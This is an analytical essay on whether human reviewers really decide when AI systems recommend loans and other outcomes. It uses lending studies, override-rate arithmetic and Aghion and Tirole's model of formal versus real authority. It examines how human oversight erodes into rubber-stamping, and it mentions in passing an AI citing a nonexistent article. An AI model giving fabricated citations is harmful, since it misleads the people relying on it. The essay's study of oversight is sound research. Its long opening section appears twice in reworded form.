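# Can AI advise without deciding? The split between cognition and authority in working organisations

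## What it means to separate cognition from authority, and how to tell whether the separation holds

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to prepare decisions that a person then makes. A bank's software scores a loan application, and a loan officer approves or refuses it. Hospitals, courts, welfare agencies and software firms have similar arrangements, in which the system analyses, ranks, drafts and recommends, and a person decides. This final human decision, which managers and lawmakers often treat as a safeguard, can only be one if the person would notice a bad recommendation and could refuse it.

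*Cognition* here means gathering evidence, analysing it, comparing options and recommending one. *Authority* is the recognised right to make a choice that binds other people or commits an organisation. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) defines authority in nearly the same way for research teams, as belonging to whoever may turn a recommendation into a consequential decision. The paper also ties authority to particular actions, so being allowed to criticise a plan does not give a participant the right to stop it.

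An *advisory output* is a score, ranking, draft or recommendation that has no effect until a person adopts it. A *binding output* takes effect without a further human choice, as when a payment system blocks a card. The hard cases are *de facto decisions*, which are formally advisory but settle the outcome in practice. A person can then hold formal authority (the right to decide under a law, contract or procedure) without real authority (effective control over what happens). Economists have modelled how this happens.

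Real authority depends on who steers the work, not on how much of it each party does. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, separates steering from carrying out mental steps. A person can leave the searching and calculating to an AI system and still set the question, the criteria and the stopping point and make the final judgement, while someone who does most of the steps by hand may still accept the system's framing of the problem and its idea of a good answer.

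### One loan application, step by step

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, interviewed 19 experts on consumer lending in Germany. An adviser at a bank told them about a couple. The man had accepted a severance offer shortly before retirement, his pension would start in exactly ten months, and the severance money easily covered the gap. To the bank's rating system he was a man with no income. (The systems in that study run on fixed rules that management sets, though front-line staff often call them AI. The weak points below would be the same with a learned model.)

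Suppose the couple applies online, starting with a form. A banking expert complained to the researchers that such forms have no free-text field. If the form has nowhere to enter a severance payment, the most important fact about this application never enters the process. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that authority already begins around this stage, when a system turns risk into a probability and opportunity into an eligibility threshold.

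The next step is filtering, in which the rating system shows a green light for approval, a red one for rejection and a yellow one when it reaches no clear result. A yellow light is hardly even advice, because it sends the file to a risk analyst who considers further criteria and decides largely independently of the system. Our couple gets a red light. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), the Berlin institute's summary of its study, reports that front-desk staff have no decision-making authority where the data is clear, so a red light is normally a de facto decision. But one interviewee recalled parents on parental leave who got a home loan because a colleague said to do everything manually. Such exceptions depend on applicants talking to an employee and on that employee noticing the problem. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which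 finance workers merely passed on to customers the approvals and denials that their automated underwriting systems produced.

Now let the couple reach a loan officer with real power. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender with such officers. Its AI model draws on more than 20,000 variables and produces a report that recommends approval or denial, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. That leaves plenty of room for judgement, but the report has already done several things:

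- It chose the evidence. Nobody reads 20,000 variables, so the officer starts from the ones that made it into the report.
- It set a default. An officer who agrees with the recommended rate has nothing more to do, whereas one who disagrees needs another number and perhaps a justification.
- It may have drafted the reasons. An officer who opens a fluent argument for refusal meets one side's case before forming a view.

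Qualifications can also drop out on the way to the person who signs, so that "high risk unless the pension is confirmed" becomes "high risk". *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) puts this loss at the centre of its theory.

Ranking influences decisions by directing attention. If the software sorts the officer's queue by expected profit and the day ends before the officer reaches the last ten files, the ranking has decided what happens to them, at least for that day. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) places recruiters with shortlists and procurement directors with ranked suppliers in the same situation. The signature on a decision identifies who was accountable for it, but not necessarily who shaped it.

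Finally, an output can trigger another system. If the couple's score goes straight to a program that sends refusal letters, the score takes effect before any officer opens the file, and an officer who wants to help the couple has to reverse a refusal.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) treats a decision point as a set of options, the information available and a criterion for judging. An earlier decision *dominates* a later one if its outcome determines any of these. Form fields fix the information, filters remove options, and a score threshold supplies the criterion. Defaults fall outside this definition because they change only the effort it takes to disagree. They still matter, since interface choices can shift effective authority whatever a system's formal label, as can the framing of confidence, a risk that *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World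 Model* (2026) warns about.

### Approving every case, or watching and stepping in

People usually call all these arrangements "human in the loop", but the phrase is too broad. For *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the European Central Bank met 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. The banks reported that AI supported human decisions except on small retail loans, which they often automated. But at some banks, the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers who asked.

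Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphor with a causal question: would the process still produce a decision if the person did nothing? If it would not, the person is in the loop. If decisions go out by default and the person can prevent or change them, the person is on the loop. A system that acts when someone approves may look almost identical on screen to one that acts unless someone vetoes within a set time, and an influential scale of automation puts them at neighbouring levels, five and six. Baum and Laux hold that the human role differs in kind between the two. The difference matters when the person is away, because the first system then does nothing while the second carries out its recommendation.

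They also divide monitoring by time. A monitor may watch live and intervene at once, review past decisions periodically and correct future ones, or set limits in advance and revise them with experience. At the German bank, the risk analyst with a yellow-light file is a gate, the auditors who examine the process later are periodic monitors, and the managers who set and revise the rules act in advance. The auditors and managers may help the next couple in this situation, but they don't help this one.

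Someone whose approval is required does not necessarily check what they approve. *Rubber-stamping* means approving a recommendation without examining it, and Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared monitor can give better protection than an approver who rubber-stamps. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it oneself. The two often occur together, but they have different causes and probably different cures. A conscientious officer can read the whole file and still give the machine's score too much weight, while another may distrust the score but approve it because 60 files are waiting. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that still look like human control while the actual control weakens. Zheng and colleagues consider approval meaningful only when the approver can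 inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and override or escalate in practice.

### Why organisations keep a person at all

The most common reason is that somebody has to be accountable for the decision. Züger and colleagues, drawing on the legal literature, discuss a bad version of this motive, in which a firm adds a person mainly so that the person can be held liable.

Contestability means that people affected by an outcome can challenge it and have it looked at afresh. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) asks whether an appeal really leads to re-examination by a different judge. It also cautions against reading much into few complaints, since people may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it.

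The safety argument is that a person can stop a harmful output, or a whole malfunctioning system, before the damage spreads. Sometimes the motive is commercial. The lender that Chen and colleagues studied let its model decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators' caps on interest rates then limited how much more the model could charge riskier borrowers. It rejected more applicants than the company wanted, so the company brought loan officers back.

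### Testing whether the person decides

A high acceptance rate does not by itself show that people are deferring to a system. If a system's loan recommendations are right 97% of the time, a loan officer who reviewed them perfectly would accept 97% of them. Agreement also does not show whether people relied on the advice or had reached the same view themselves, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out.

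The *override rate* is the share of all recommendations that reviewers reject or change. The *error-catching rate* is the share of wrong or harmful recommendations that they reject. Suppose three hypothetical reviewers check the same 1,000 loan files. Each file has a yes-or-no recommendation, and 30 of the recommendations are wrong. One reviewer is careful, one is inattentive, and one objects to 37 files picked at random.

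| Reviewer | Wrong advice rejected (of 30) | Right advice rejected (of 970) | Override rate | Error-catching rate | Wrong outcomes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 27 | 10 | 3.7% | 90% | 13 |
| Inattentive | 3 | 7 | 1.0% | 10% | 34 |
| Random | about 1 | about 36 | 3.7% | about 4% | about 65 |

The careful and inattentive reviewers differ by only 2.7 points in how often they override, but by 80 points in how many errors they catch. The careful and random reviewers have the same override rate. Without a reviewer there would have been 30 wrong outcomes, so the inattentive reviewer is slightly worse than none.

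The reason is arithmetic. If $e$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, $h$ the error-catching rate and $f$ the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects, then

$$\text{override rate} = e\,h + (1-e)\,f.$$

The override rate becomes a weaker measure of the reviewer as the adviser improves. With $e = 0.03$, a reviewer who catches every error has an override rate only three points higher than one who catches none, and a modest change in $f$ can completely hide that difference.

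*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) combines $h$ and $f$ into a measure from signal detection theory of how well a reviewer tells bad work from good: $d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The careful reviewer scores about 3.6, the inattentive one about 1.2 and the random one 0. The criterion separately measures how much evidence a reviewer requires before objecting. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual accuracy and agreement figures don't show when a system's design has shifted the criterion.

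People can override an AI adviser often and still miss most of its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They rejected wrong advice in 9.7% of trials, which means they caught about 39% of the errors, and rejected good advice in the other 20.8%. Their accuracy was about 64%, compared with the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice. Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of error-catching. Between the plainest display and the most detailed one, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9% while the share of errors caught fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The study was too small to firmly establish that drop across its four displays, but the pattern is what one would see if people simply agreed more often with a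 mostly correct adviser.

The Chinese lender shows the same thing. The AI model had recommended denying 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024, so the officers were clearly not rubber-stamping its advice. Yet Chen and colleagues, who could only examine approved loans, estimate that the officers' decisions earned less than the model's terms would have, by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent, with a median difference close to zero. I read this as a case where authority stayed with people but their judgement added little on average, and a single number would not show both.

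## What it means to separate cognition from authority, and how to tell whether the separation holds

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to prepare decisions that a person then makes. A bank's software scores a loan application, for example, and a loan officer approves or refuses it. Hospitals, courts, welfare agencies and software firms similarly use AI to analyse, rank, draft and recommend, and leave the final decision to a person. Managers and lawmakers often treat this human decision as a safeguard, but it can be one only if the person would notice a bad recommendation and could refuse it.

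*Cognition* here means gathering evidence, analysing it, comparing options and recommending one. *Authority* is the recognised right to make a choice that binds other people or commits an organisation. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) define authority in research teams similarly, as belonging to whoever may turn a recommendation into a consequential decision. They add that authority attaches to particular actions, so the right to criticise a plan does not include the right to stop it.

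An *advisory output* is a score, ranking, draft or recommendation that has no effect until a person adopts it. A *binding output* takes effect without a further human choice, as when a payment system blocks a card. The hard cases are *de facto decisions*, which are formally advisory but in practice settle the outcome. They separate formal authority, the right to decide granted by a law, contract or procedure, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Economists have modelled how this separation arises.

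The share of the work each party does doesn't show who holds real authority. In *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, Ru (2026) distinguishes carrying out a mental step from steering. Someone who leaves the searching and calculating to an AI system can still set the question, the criteria and the stopping point, and make the final judgement. It is also possible to do most of the steps by hand while accepting the system's framing of the problem and its standard for a good answer.

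### One loan application, step by step

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, interviewed 19 experts on consumer lending in Germany. An adviser at a bank told them about a couple. The man had accepted a severance offer shortly before retirement, his pension would start in exactly ten months, and the severance money easily covered the gap. In the bank's rating system he counted as a man with no income. (The systems in that study run on fixed rules that management sets, though front-line staff often call them AI. The weak points below would be the same with a learned model.)

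Suppose the couple applies online, starting with a form. A banking expert complained to the researchers that such forms have no free-text field. If the form has no box for a severance payment, the most important fact about this application never enters the process. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that authority often begins around this stage, when a system turns risk into a probability and opportunity into an eligibility threshold.

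The next step is filtering, in which the rating system shows a green light for approval, a red one for rejection and a yellow one when it reaches no clear result. A yellow light gives hardly any advice and sends the file to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and decides largely independently of the system. The couple gets a red light. According to HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary from the Berlin institute behind the study, front-desk staff have no decision-making authority where the data is clear, so a red light is normally a de facto decision. Staff can sometimes bypass the system. One interviewee recalled parents on parental leave who got a home loan because a colleague said to do everything manually. This depends on the applicants talking to an employee who notices the problem. In a more extreme case, *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes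 finance workers who merely passed on to customers the approvals and denials that their automated underwriting systems produced.

Now suppose the couple reaches a loan officer with real power. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender with such officers. Its AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to produce a report that recommends approval or denial, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

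That leaves plenty of room for judgement, but the report narrows it. Nobody reads 20,000 variables, so the officer starts from the evidence in the report. The recommended rate works as a default because accepting it takes no further work, while rejecting it requires another number and perhaps a justification. If the software also drafts the reasons, the officer reads a fluent case for refusal before forming a view. Qualifications can also be lost on the way to the person who signs, so that "high risk until the pension office confirms the date" becomes "high risk". *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) puts this loss at the centre of its theory.

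Ranking influences decisions by directing attention. If the software sorts the officer's queue by expected profit and the officer doesn't reach the last ten files, those files go unreviewed that day because of their rank. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes the same effect on recruiters with shortlists and procurement directors with ranked suppliers. A signature identifies who was accountable for a decision, but someone or something else may have shaped it.

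An output can also trigger another system. If the couple's score feeds straight into a program that sends refusal letters, the score takes effect before any officer opens the file, and helping the couple then means reversing a refusal.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) treats a decision point as a set of options, the information available and a criterion for judging. An earlier decision *dominates* a later one if its outcome determines any of these three. Form fields fix the information, filters remove options, and a score threshold supplies the criterion. Defaults fit this definition less well, because they change only the effort it takes to disagree. They still matter, though. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) warns that interface choices and the framing of confidence can shift effective authority, whatever a system's formal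 label.

### Approving every case, or watching and stepping in

People usually call all these arrangements "human in the loop", but the phrase is too broad. For *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the European Central Bank met with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. The banks reported that AI supported human decisions except on small retail loans, which they often automated. But at some banks, the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers who asked.

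Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphor with a causal question: would the process still produce a decision if the person did nothing? If it would not, the person is in the loop and works like a gate. If decisions go out by default and the person can prevent or change them, the person is on the loop and works like a switch. A system that acts when someone approves and a system that acts unless someone vetoes within a set time may look almost identical on screen. An influential scale of automation puts them at neighbouring levels, five and six, but Baum and Laux hold that the human role differs in kind. The difference matters when the person is away, because the first system does nothing while the second carries out its recommendation.

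They also divide monitoring by time. A monitor may watch live and intervene at once, review past decisions periodically and correct future ones, or set limits in advance and revise them with experience. At the German bank, the risk analyst with a yellow-light file is a gate, the auditors who examine the process later are periodic monitors, and the managers who set and revise the rules act in advance. The auditors and managers may help the next couple in this situation, but not this one.

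A person whose approval is required may still provide little check on a decision. *Rubber-stamping* means approving a recommendation without examining it, and Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared monitor can give better protection than an approver who rubber-stamps. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. The two often occur together, but they have different causes and probably different cures. A conscientious officer can read the whole file and still give the score too much weight, while another may distrust the score and approve it anyway because 60 files are waiting. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that still look like control as the actual control weakens. Zheng and colleagues treat approval as meaningful only when the approver can inspect the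 evidence and the objections, request further checks, and actually override or escalate.

### Why organisations keep a person at all

An obvious reason to have a person make the decision is that somebody has to answer for it. Züger and colleagues, drawing on the legal literature, discuss a bad version of this motive, in which a firm adds a person mainly so that the person can be held liable.

Contestability means that the people affected by an outcome can challenge it and have it re-examined. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes a working appeal process as one in which a different judge does the re-examination. A low number of complaints is poor evidence that all is well, because people may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it.

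The safety argument is that a person can stop a harmful output, or a whole malfunctioning system, before the damage spreads. Sometimes the motive is commercial. The lender that Chen and colleagues studied let its model decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators' caps on interest rates then left the model less room to price in risk. Its rejections held back the company's growth, so the company brought loan officers back.

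### Testing whether the person decides

Loan officers who accept 97% of a system's recommendations may still be judging each one carefully. If the system is right 97% of the time, a perfect reviewer would accept the same share. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement also can't distinguish people who relied on the advice from people who had reached the same view themselves.

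The *override rate* is the share of all recommendations that reviewers reject or change. The *error-catching rate* is the share of wrong or harmful recommendations that they reject. For example, three imaginary reviewers each receive the same 1,000 loan files, each with a yes-or-no recommendation, of which 30 are wrong. One reviewer is careful, one is inattentive, and one objects to 37 files at random.

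| Reviewer | Wrong advice rejected (of 30) | Right advice rejected (of 970) | Override rate | Error-catching rate | Wrong outcomes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 27 | 10 | 3.7% | 90% | 13 |
| Inattentive | 3 | 7 | 1.0% | 10% | 34 |
| Random | about 1 | about 36 | 3.7% | about 4% | about 65 |

The careful and inattentive reviewers differ by 2.7 points in override rate but by 80 points in the share of errors they catch. The careful and random reviewers have the same override rate. Without a reviewer there would have been 30 wrong outcomes, and the inattentive reviewer leaves slightly more than that.

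The reason is arithmetic. If $e$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, $h$ the error-catching rate and $f$ the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects, then

$$\text{override rate} = e\,h + (1-e)\,f.$$

With $e = 0.03$, a reviewer who catches every error has an override rate only three percentage points higher than one who catches none, and a modest change in $f$ can hide that difference completely. The override rate therefore becomes a less useful measure of the reviewer as the adviser improves.

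*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) combines $h$ and $f$ into one measure of how well a checker tells bad work from good, using a formula from signal detection theory: $d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The careful reviewer scores about 3.6, the inattentive one about 1.2 and the random one 0. A separate measure, the criterion, is how much evidence a reviewer needs before objecting. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual accuracy and agreement figures don't show when a system's design has shifted the criterion.

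People can override an AI often and still miss most of its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, rejecting wrong advice in 9.7% and good advice in 20.8%, so they caught only about 39% of its errors. Their accuracy was about 64%, well below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice. Accuracy can also mislead. It was higher with the most detailed display than with the plainest (66.9% against 61.8%), but participants caught a smaller share of the errors (35.4% against 43.8%). The study could not firmly establish that error-catching fell across its four displays, but the pattern is what one would see if people simply agreed more often with a mostly correct adviser.

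Officers at the Chinese lender clearly kept their authority, since the AI model had recommended denial for 61% of the loans they approved. Yet Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned less than the model's terms would have, by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent, with a median difference close to zero.

An override rate can also be low because reviewers see errors but have no power to act on them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which means noticing a problem, from intervention, which requires the power to stop or change something. A front-desk employee who knows that a couple can repay a loan but cannot overrule the system's red light would record zero overrides.

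Measuring how many errors a reviewer catches also requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Lenders often don't know, since a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI-written software, proposes planting known faults and counting how many the reviewer finds. It also argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That test is too harsh over a short run, because at a 3% error rate more than half of all 20-file batches will contain no errors. Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, which makes it possible to tell agreement from deference.

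The most direct test is to keep the case the same and change only the advice. For example, two comparable groups of loan officers could review identical files, with one group shown "approve" and the other "refuse". The advice has no influence if both groups grant the same number of loans, and it determines the decision if every outcome changes with it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) uses this design. Participants chose a pension portfolio, saw a recommendation from one of two OpenAI models, and could then revise their choice. GPT-4 Turbo favoured more aggressive portfolios, while GPT-4o favoured more conservative ones.

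Some influence is healthy, because a sensible officer gives weight to a good adviser, but it is worrying when the advice is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures acceptance separately for right and wrong advice, in some datasets by comparison with people who saw no advice. If 40% of that control group reach a different answer from a wrong recommendation, but only 10% of the advised group do, the advice has swayed three quarters of the people who would otherwise have disagreed with it.

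Researchers can also hold the AI's advice constant and vary whether a person reviews it. LendingClub, an American online lender, randomly selected some borrowers for human review. *Second Opinions* compares borrowers with identical observable credit profiles and finds that human review led to significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' adjustments also helped predict defaults after accounting for the AI's prediction, so the reviewers both changed outcomes and had information that the model lacked.

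Where you run such a test in the workflow matters as much as which test you run. If half of the 30 wrong recommendations are red lights that never reach a reviewer, the careful reviewer's 90% becomes 45% for the lender as a whole. For the couple with the severance payment, the informative test is to change their red light to yellow at the filter, leave the rest of the file alone, and see whether they get the loan.

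## A model of how an adviser gains real authority

Suppose the couple's file does reach a loan officer who is allowed to overrule the system. Whether she examines it closely depends on how much effort that takes and what she expects to gain. Economists modelled this choice long before banks used AI, because boards and managers face it with human subordinates.

In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) defined authority without reference to job titles. He wrote that people accept authority when they let someone else's decision guide their behaviour, whatever they think of its merits. For example, a line officer who follows an accounting department's rules on requisitions accepts its authority on that subject, even though the department isn't the officer's boss. By that test, a loan officer who forwards an AI system's recommendation regardless of her own view has accepted the system's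 authority over that loan. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) later asked what limits it is rational to place on authority.

### The reviewer's choice

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, started from Simon's definition and asked how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority. In their model, a principal (here, the reviewer) has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent (the adviser) investigates them and recommends one. At first neither knows what any project is worth, and at least one project is so bad that nobody would choose blindly.

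The adviser has probability $e$ of learning what the projects are worth, and the reviewer has probability $E$. The reviewer's best option is worth $B$ to her. The adviser recommends his own favourite, which is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests align. The effort of investigating reduces her payoff by $g(E)$, which rises ever more steeply as $E$ increases.

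If she knows the answer, she takes her best option. If only the adviser knows, she accepts his proposal, since her alternatives are to do nothing or to pick blindly, and both are worse than $\alpha B$. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

$$u = EB + (1-E)\,e\alpha B - g(E).$$

A small increase in $E$ gains her $B$, loses her the $e\alpha B$ that she would have got from the adviser anyway, and costs $g'(E)$. She stops investigating where these balance:

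$$g'(E) = B(1-\alpha e).$$

The better informed and better aligned the adviser is, the less the reviewer gains by investigating for herself. The adviser has real authority when he is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability $(1-E)e$. That probability can rise a lot without any change to the formal rules.

As an example, let $B = 1$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $g(E) = cE^2/2$, which gives $E = (1-0.9e)/c$. This example simplifies the cost function and holds $e$ fixed, although in the full model the adviser also chooses how hard to work. Doubling $c$ is a crude way to represent urgency.

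| Adviser | $e$ | $c$ | Reviewer knows ($E$) | Adviser's real authority | Overrides | Value of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Knows half the time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 2.8% | 0.75 |
| Nearly always knows | 0.95 | 1 | 0.145 | 0.81 | 1.4% | 0.88 |
| Nearly always knows, urgent case | 0.95 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.7% | 0.87 |

In the override column, $\alpha$ is the chance that both parties prefer the same option, a special case in the paper, so she overrides with probability $Ee(1-\alpha)$. Between the second and third rows, the adviser's real authority more than triples, while overrides fall by less than 1.5 percentage points. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting overrides as one way to measure real authority, but they warn that the count misses proposals an agent never makes because he expects to lose. The count could also miss proposals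 that a system leaves out because it was trained on what reviewers accepted in the past.

The last column leaves out the reviewer's effort. With that effort included, her payoff rises from 0.60 with the weaker adviser to 0.87 with the better one, so she has good reason to welcome the improvement. The couple care only about the decision, and for them the weaker adviser is worse than none, because the reviewer cuts back her own checking well before the adviser is good enough to make up for it. Advice lowers the value of the decision only when checking takes little effort, and in this version it never does so when $c$ is 2 or above.

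Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study this gap between the reviewer's payoff and the quality of her decision in a more general model, where a person receives advice before deciding how much more information to gather. Advice never worsens decisions on average if the truth can take only two forms, but it can if there are three. In their example, a treatment greatly helps severe patients, slightly helps low-risk ones and harms those with a contraindication. Accurate advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip tests she would otherwise have run, which makes her decisions worse on average.

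Timing matters in Aghion and Tirole's model too. In the version above, the reviewer and adviser investigate simultaneously, but a loan officer usually sees the recommendation first. An ignorant adviser in the model admits it and proposes nothing, so any proposal comes from an adviser who knows. When the reviewer investigates only after receiving a proposal, the condition therefore no longer depends on $e$ and becomes $g'(E) = B(1-\alpha)$, which gives $E = 0.1$ (with $c = 1$) for both advisers in the table.

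Many AI systems return an answer for every file. If their uninformed guesses are worth nothing on average, the original condition applies again, because the reviewer can no longer tell a guess from a finding. If a guess does damage $L$, she gains a further $(1-e)L$ by looking. With $e = 0.95$ and $L = 10B$, she would raise $E$ from 0.145 to 0.645. So a reviewer who bears the harm from rare disasters should check even a good adviser quite often.

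People seem to behave somewhat like this. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described adjusting their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. But some lapses were less deliberate. One participant didn't notice how little they had been checking until the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

### How reviewers lose control while keeping the right to decide

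Aghion and Tirole describe several ways a reviewer can lose control, and the simplest is overload. If she has $m$ advisers and her cost depends on her total effort, then with the quadratic cost she divides the same total attention among them. With ten advisers who each know the answer half the time, her chance of knowing the answer on any one file falls from 0.55 to 0.055, and each adviser's real authority rises from 0.23 to 0.47. Better accuracy may not make up for the extra volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, but still makes 50% more harmful approvals.

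For urgency, Aghion and Tirole suppose that an option earns nothing until the reviewer approves it and becomes obsolete after a time $T$. Leaving out discounting, she should approve at once if

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \ge hT,$$

where $h$ is the rate at which checking would initially turn up the answer. Suppose an officer would need about a day to work out the best loan terms. With $\alpha = 0.9$, checking pays only if the decision matters for more than nine days, and with $\alpha = 0.99$ only if it matters for more than 99.

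Lenient rules let the adviser act first. The paper's closest case is "contingent delegation", in which the reviewer can stop a project after it has started, but doing so causes some loss. She stops it only when letting it run would cause a greater loss. An officer who can reverse a refusal only after the letter has gone out is in the same position, so she lets small errors stand.

A superior can also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. She lets minor proposals through even when she knows of a better option, so that her subordinates keep bringing her ideas. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping because she gives way knowingly, though a log of approvals would look the same in both cases.

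Adding superiors may not help. Suppose two officers share the gain from a good decision equally and either can investigate. Each bears the full cost of investigating but gets only half the benefit, and hopes the other will do it. With the weaker adviser and the quadratic cost, the chance that at least one of them knows the answer is 0.38, compared with 0.55 for a single officer. The result can reverse if the cost of checking rises very steeply, because it is then easier for two people to do a little each than for one to do a lot. If the superiors want different things, an adviser may play them off against each other, or face more vetoes.

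Better performance measurement also shifts control to the adviser. Paying subordinates for measured results aligns their interests with the boss's, so the boss has less reason to check. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where headquarters gave little attention to the mature businesses and ran them through budgets and bonuses. Headquarters stayed closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where good bonus schemes were harder to design.

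### When it is rational to approve without looking

With the better adviser in the table, an officer who never checked a file would have a payoff of 0.855, and checking the optimal amount would raise it only to 0.866. Approving most files unread is therefore close to the best she can do, at least if her estimates of $\alpha$ and $e$ are right and she bears the consequences of her mistakes.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, reach a similar result from a simpler rule. A person gains $\gamma$ from a correct decision, loses $\beta$ from a wrong one, and pays $\lambda$ in effort to solve the case alone. Accepting the AI's answer is then rational whenever

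$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta},$$

where $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the chances that the AI and the person are right. With $\gamma = \beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, someone who would be right 95% of the time should still defer to an AI that is right 86% of the time. The person in this example understands the odds perfectly and has no automation bias.

An employer can pay reviewers to check more carefully, but this costs more as the AI improves. In the model in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), the AI errs with probability $p$, and the final output is wrong only if the reviewer misses the error. A bonus for correct output rewards the reviewer's effort only in the fraction $p$ of cases where the AI errs. If $p$ falls from 10% to 1%, the employer must offer ten times the bonus to get the same effort, and the required bonus grows without limit as $p$ approaches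 zero. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that a rational firm may respond by giving up on oversight or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

These arguments assume that the reviewer knows how good the advice is. Suppose an update lowers $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.5 without her knowledge. She keeps choosing $E = 0.145$, although the right level is now about 0.53. She can learn of the change only from the files she investigates. In 100 files she looks into about 14, and should find around seven disagreements where she used to find one or two, so she will probably notice. If she has ten such queues, she looks into only one or two files per hundred in each, and a queue could go wrong for a long time before she had enough evidence to tell. Low effort makes sense when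 the adviser is trustworthy, but it also means she takes longer to discover that the adviser no longer is. Reviewers' beliefs about an adviser can also be wrong from the start. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers' misperceptions of an AI's capability affect their effort, and therefore whether a better AI produces better joint results.

Shared errors are a separate problem, because Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinates' tasks are independent. If 1,000 loan recommendations each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 100 will be wrong, give or take ten. If the errors all come from one shared flaw, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are wrong. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, and the reviewer in the model is risk-neutral, so she treats them alike. But a bank that could survive 100 bad loans and not 1,000 should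 treat them differently.

A shared flaw also makes each check more valuable, since an officer who discovers that the system mishandles severance payments has found an error that affects every such file. But she weighs the effort of checking only against the benefit to her own file. If 50 officers use the same system, the other 49 gain from her discovery, and she gets nothing for helping them. I think this is the strongest objection to treating individually rational approval as good enough, because each officer can behave sensibly while the bank as a whole checks far too little.

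### What changes when the adviser is an AI system

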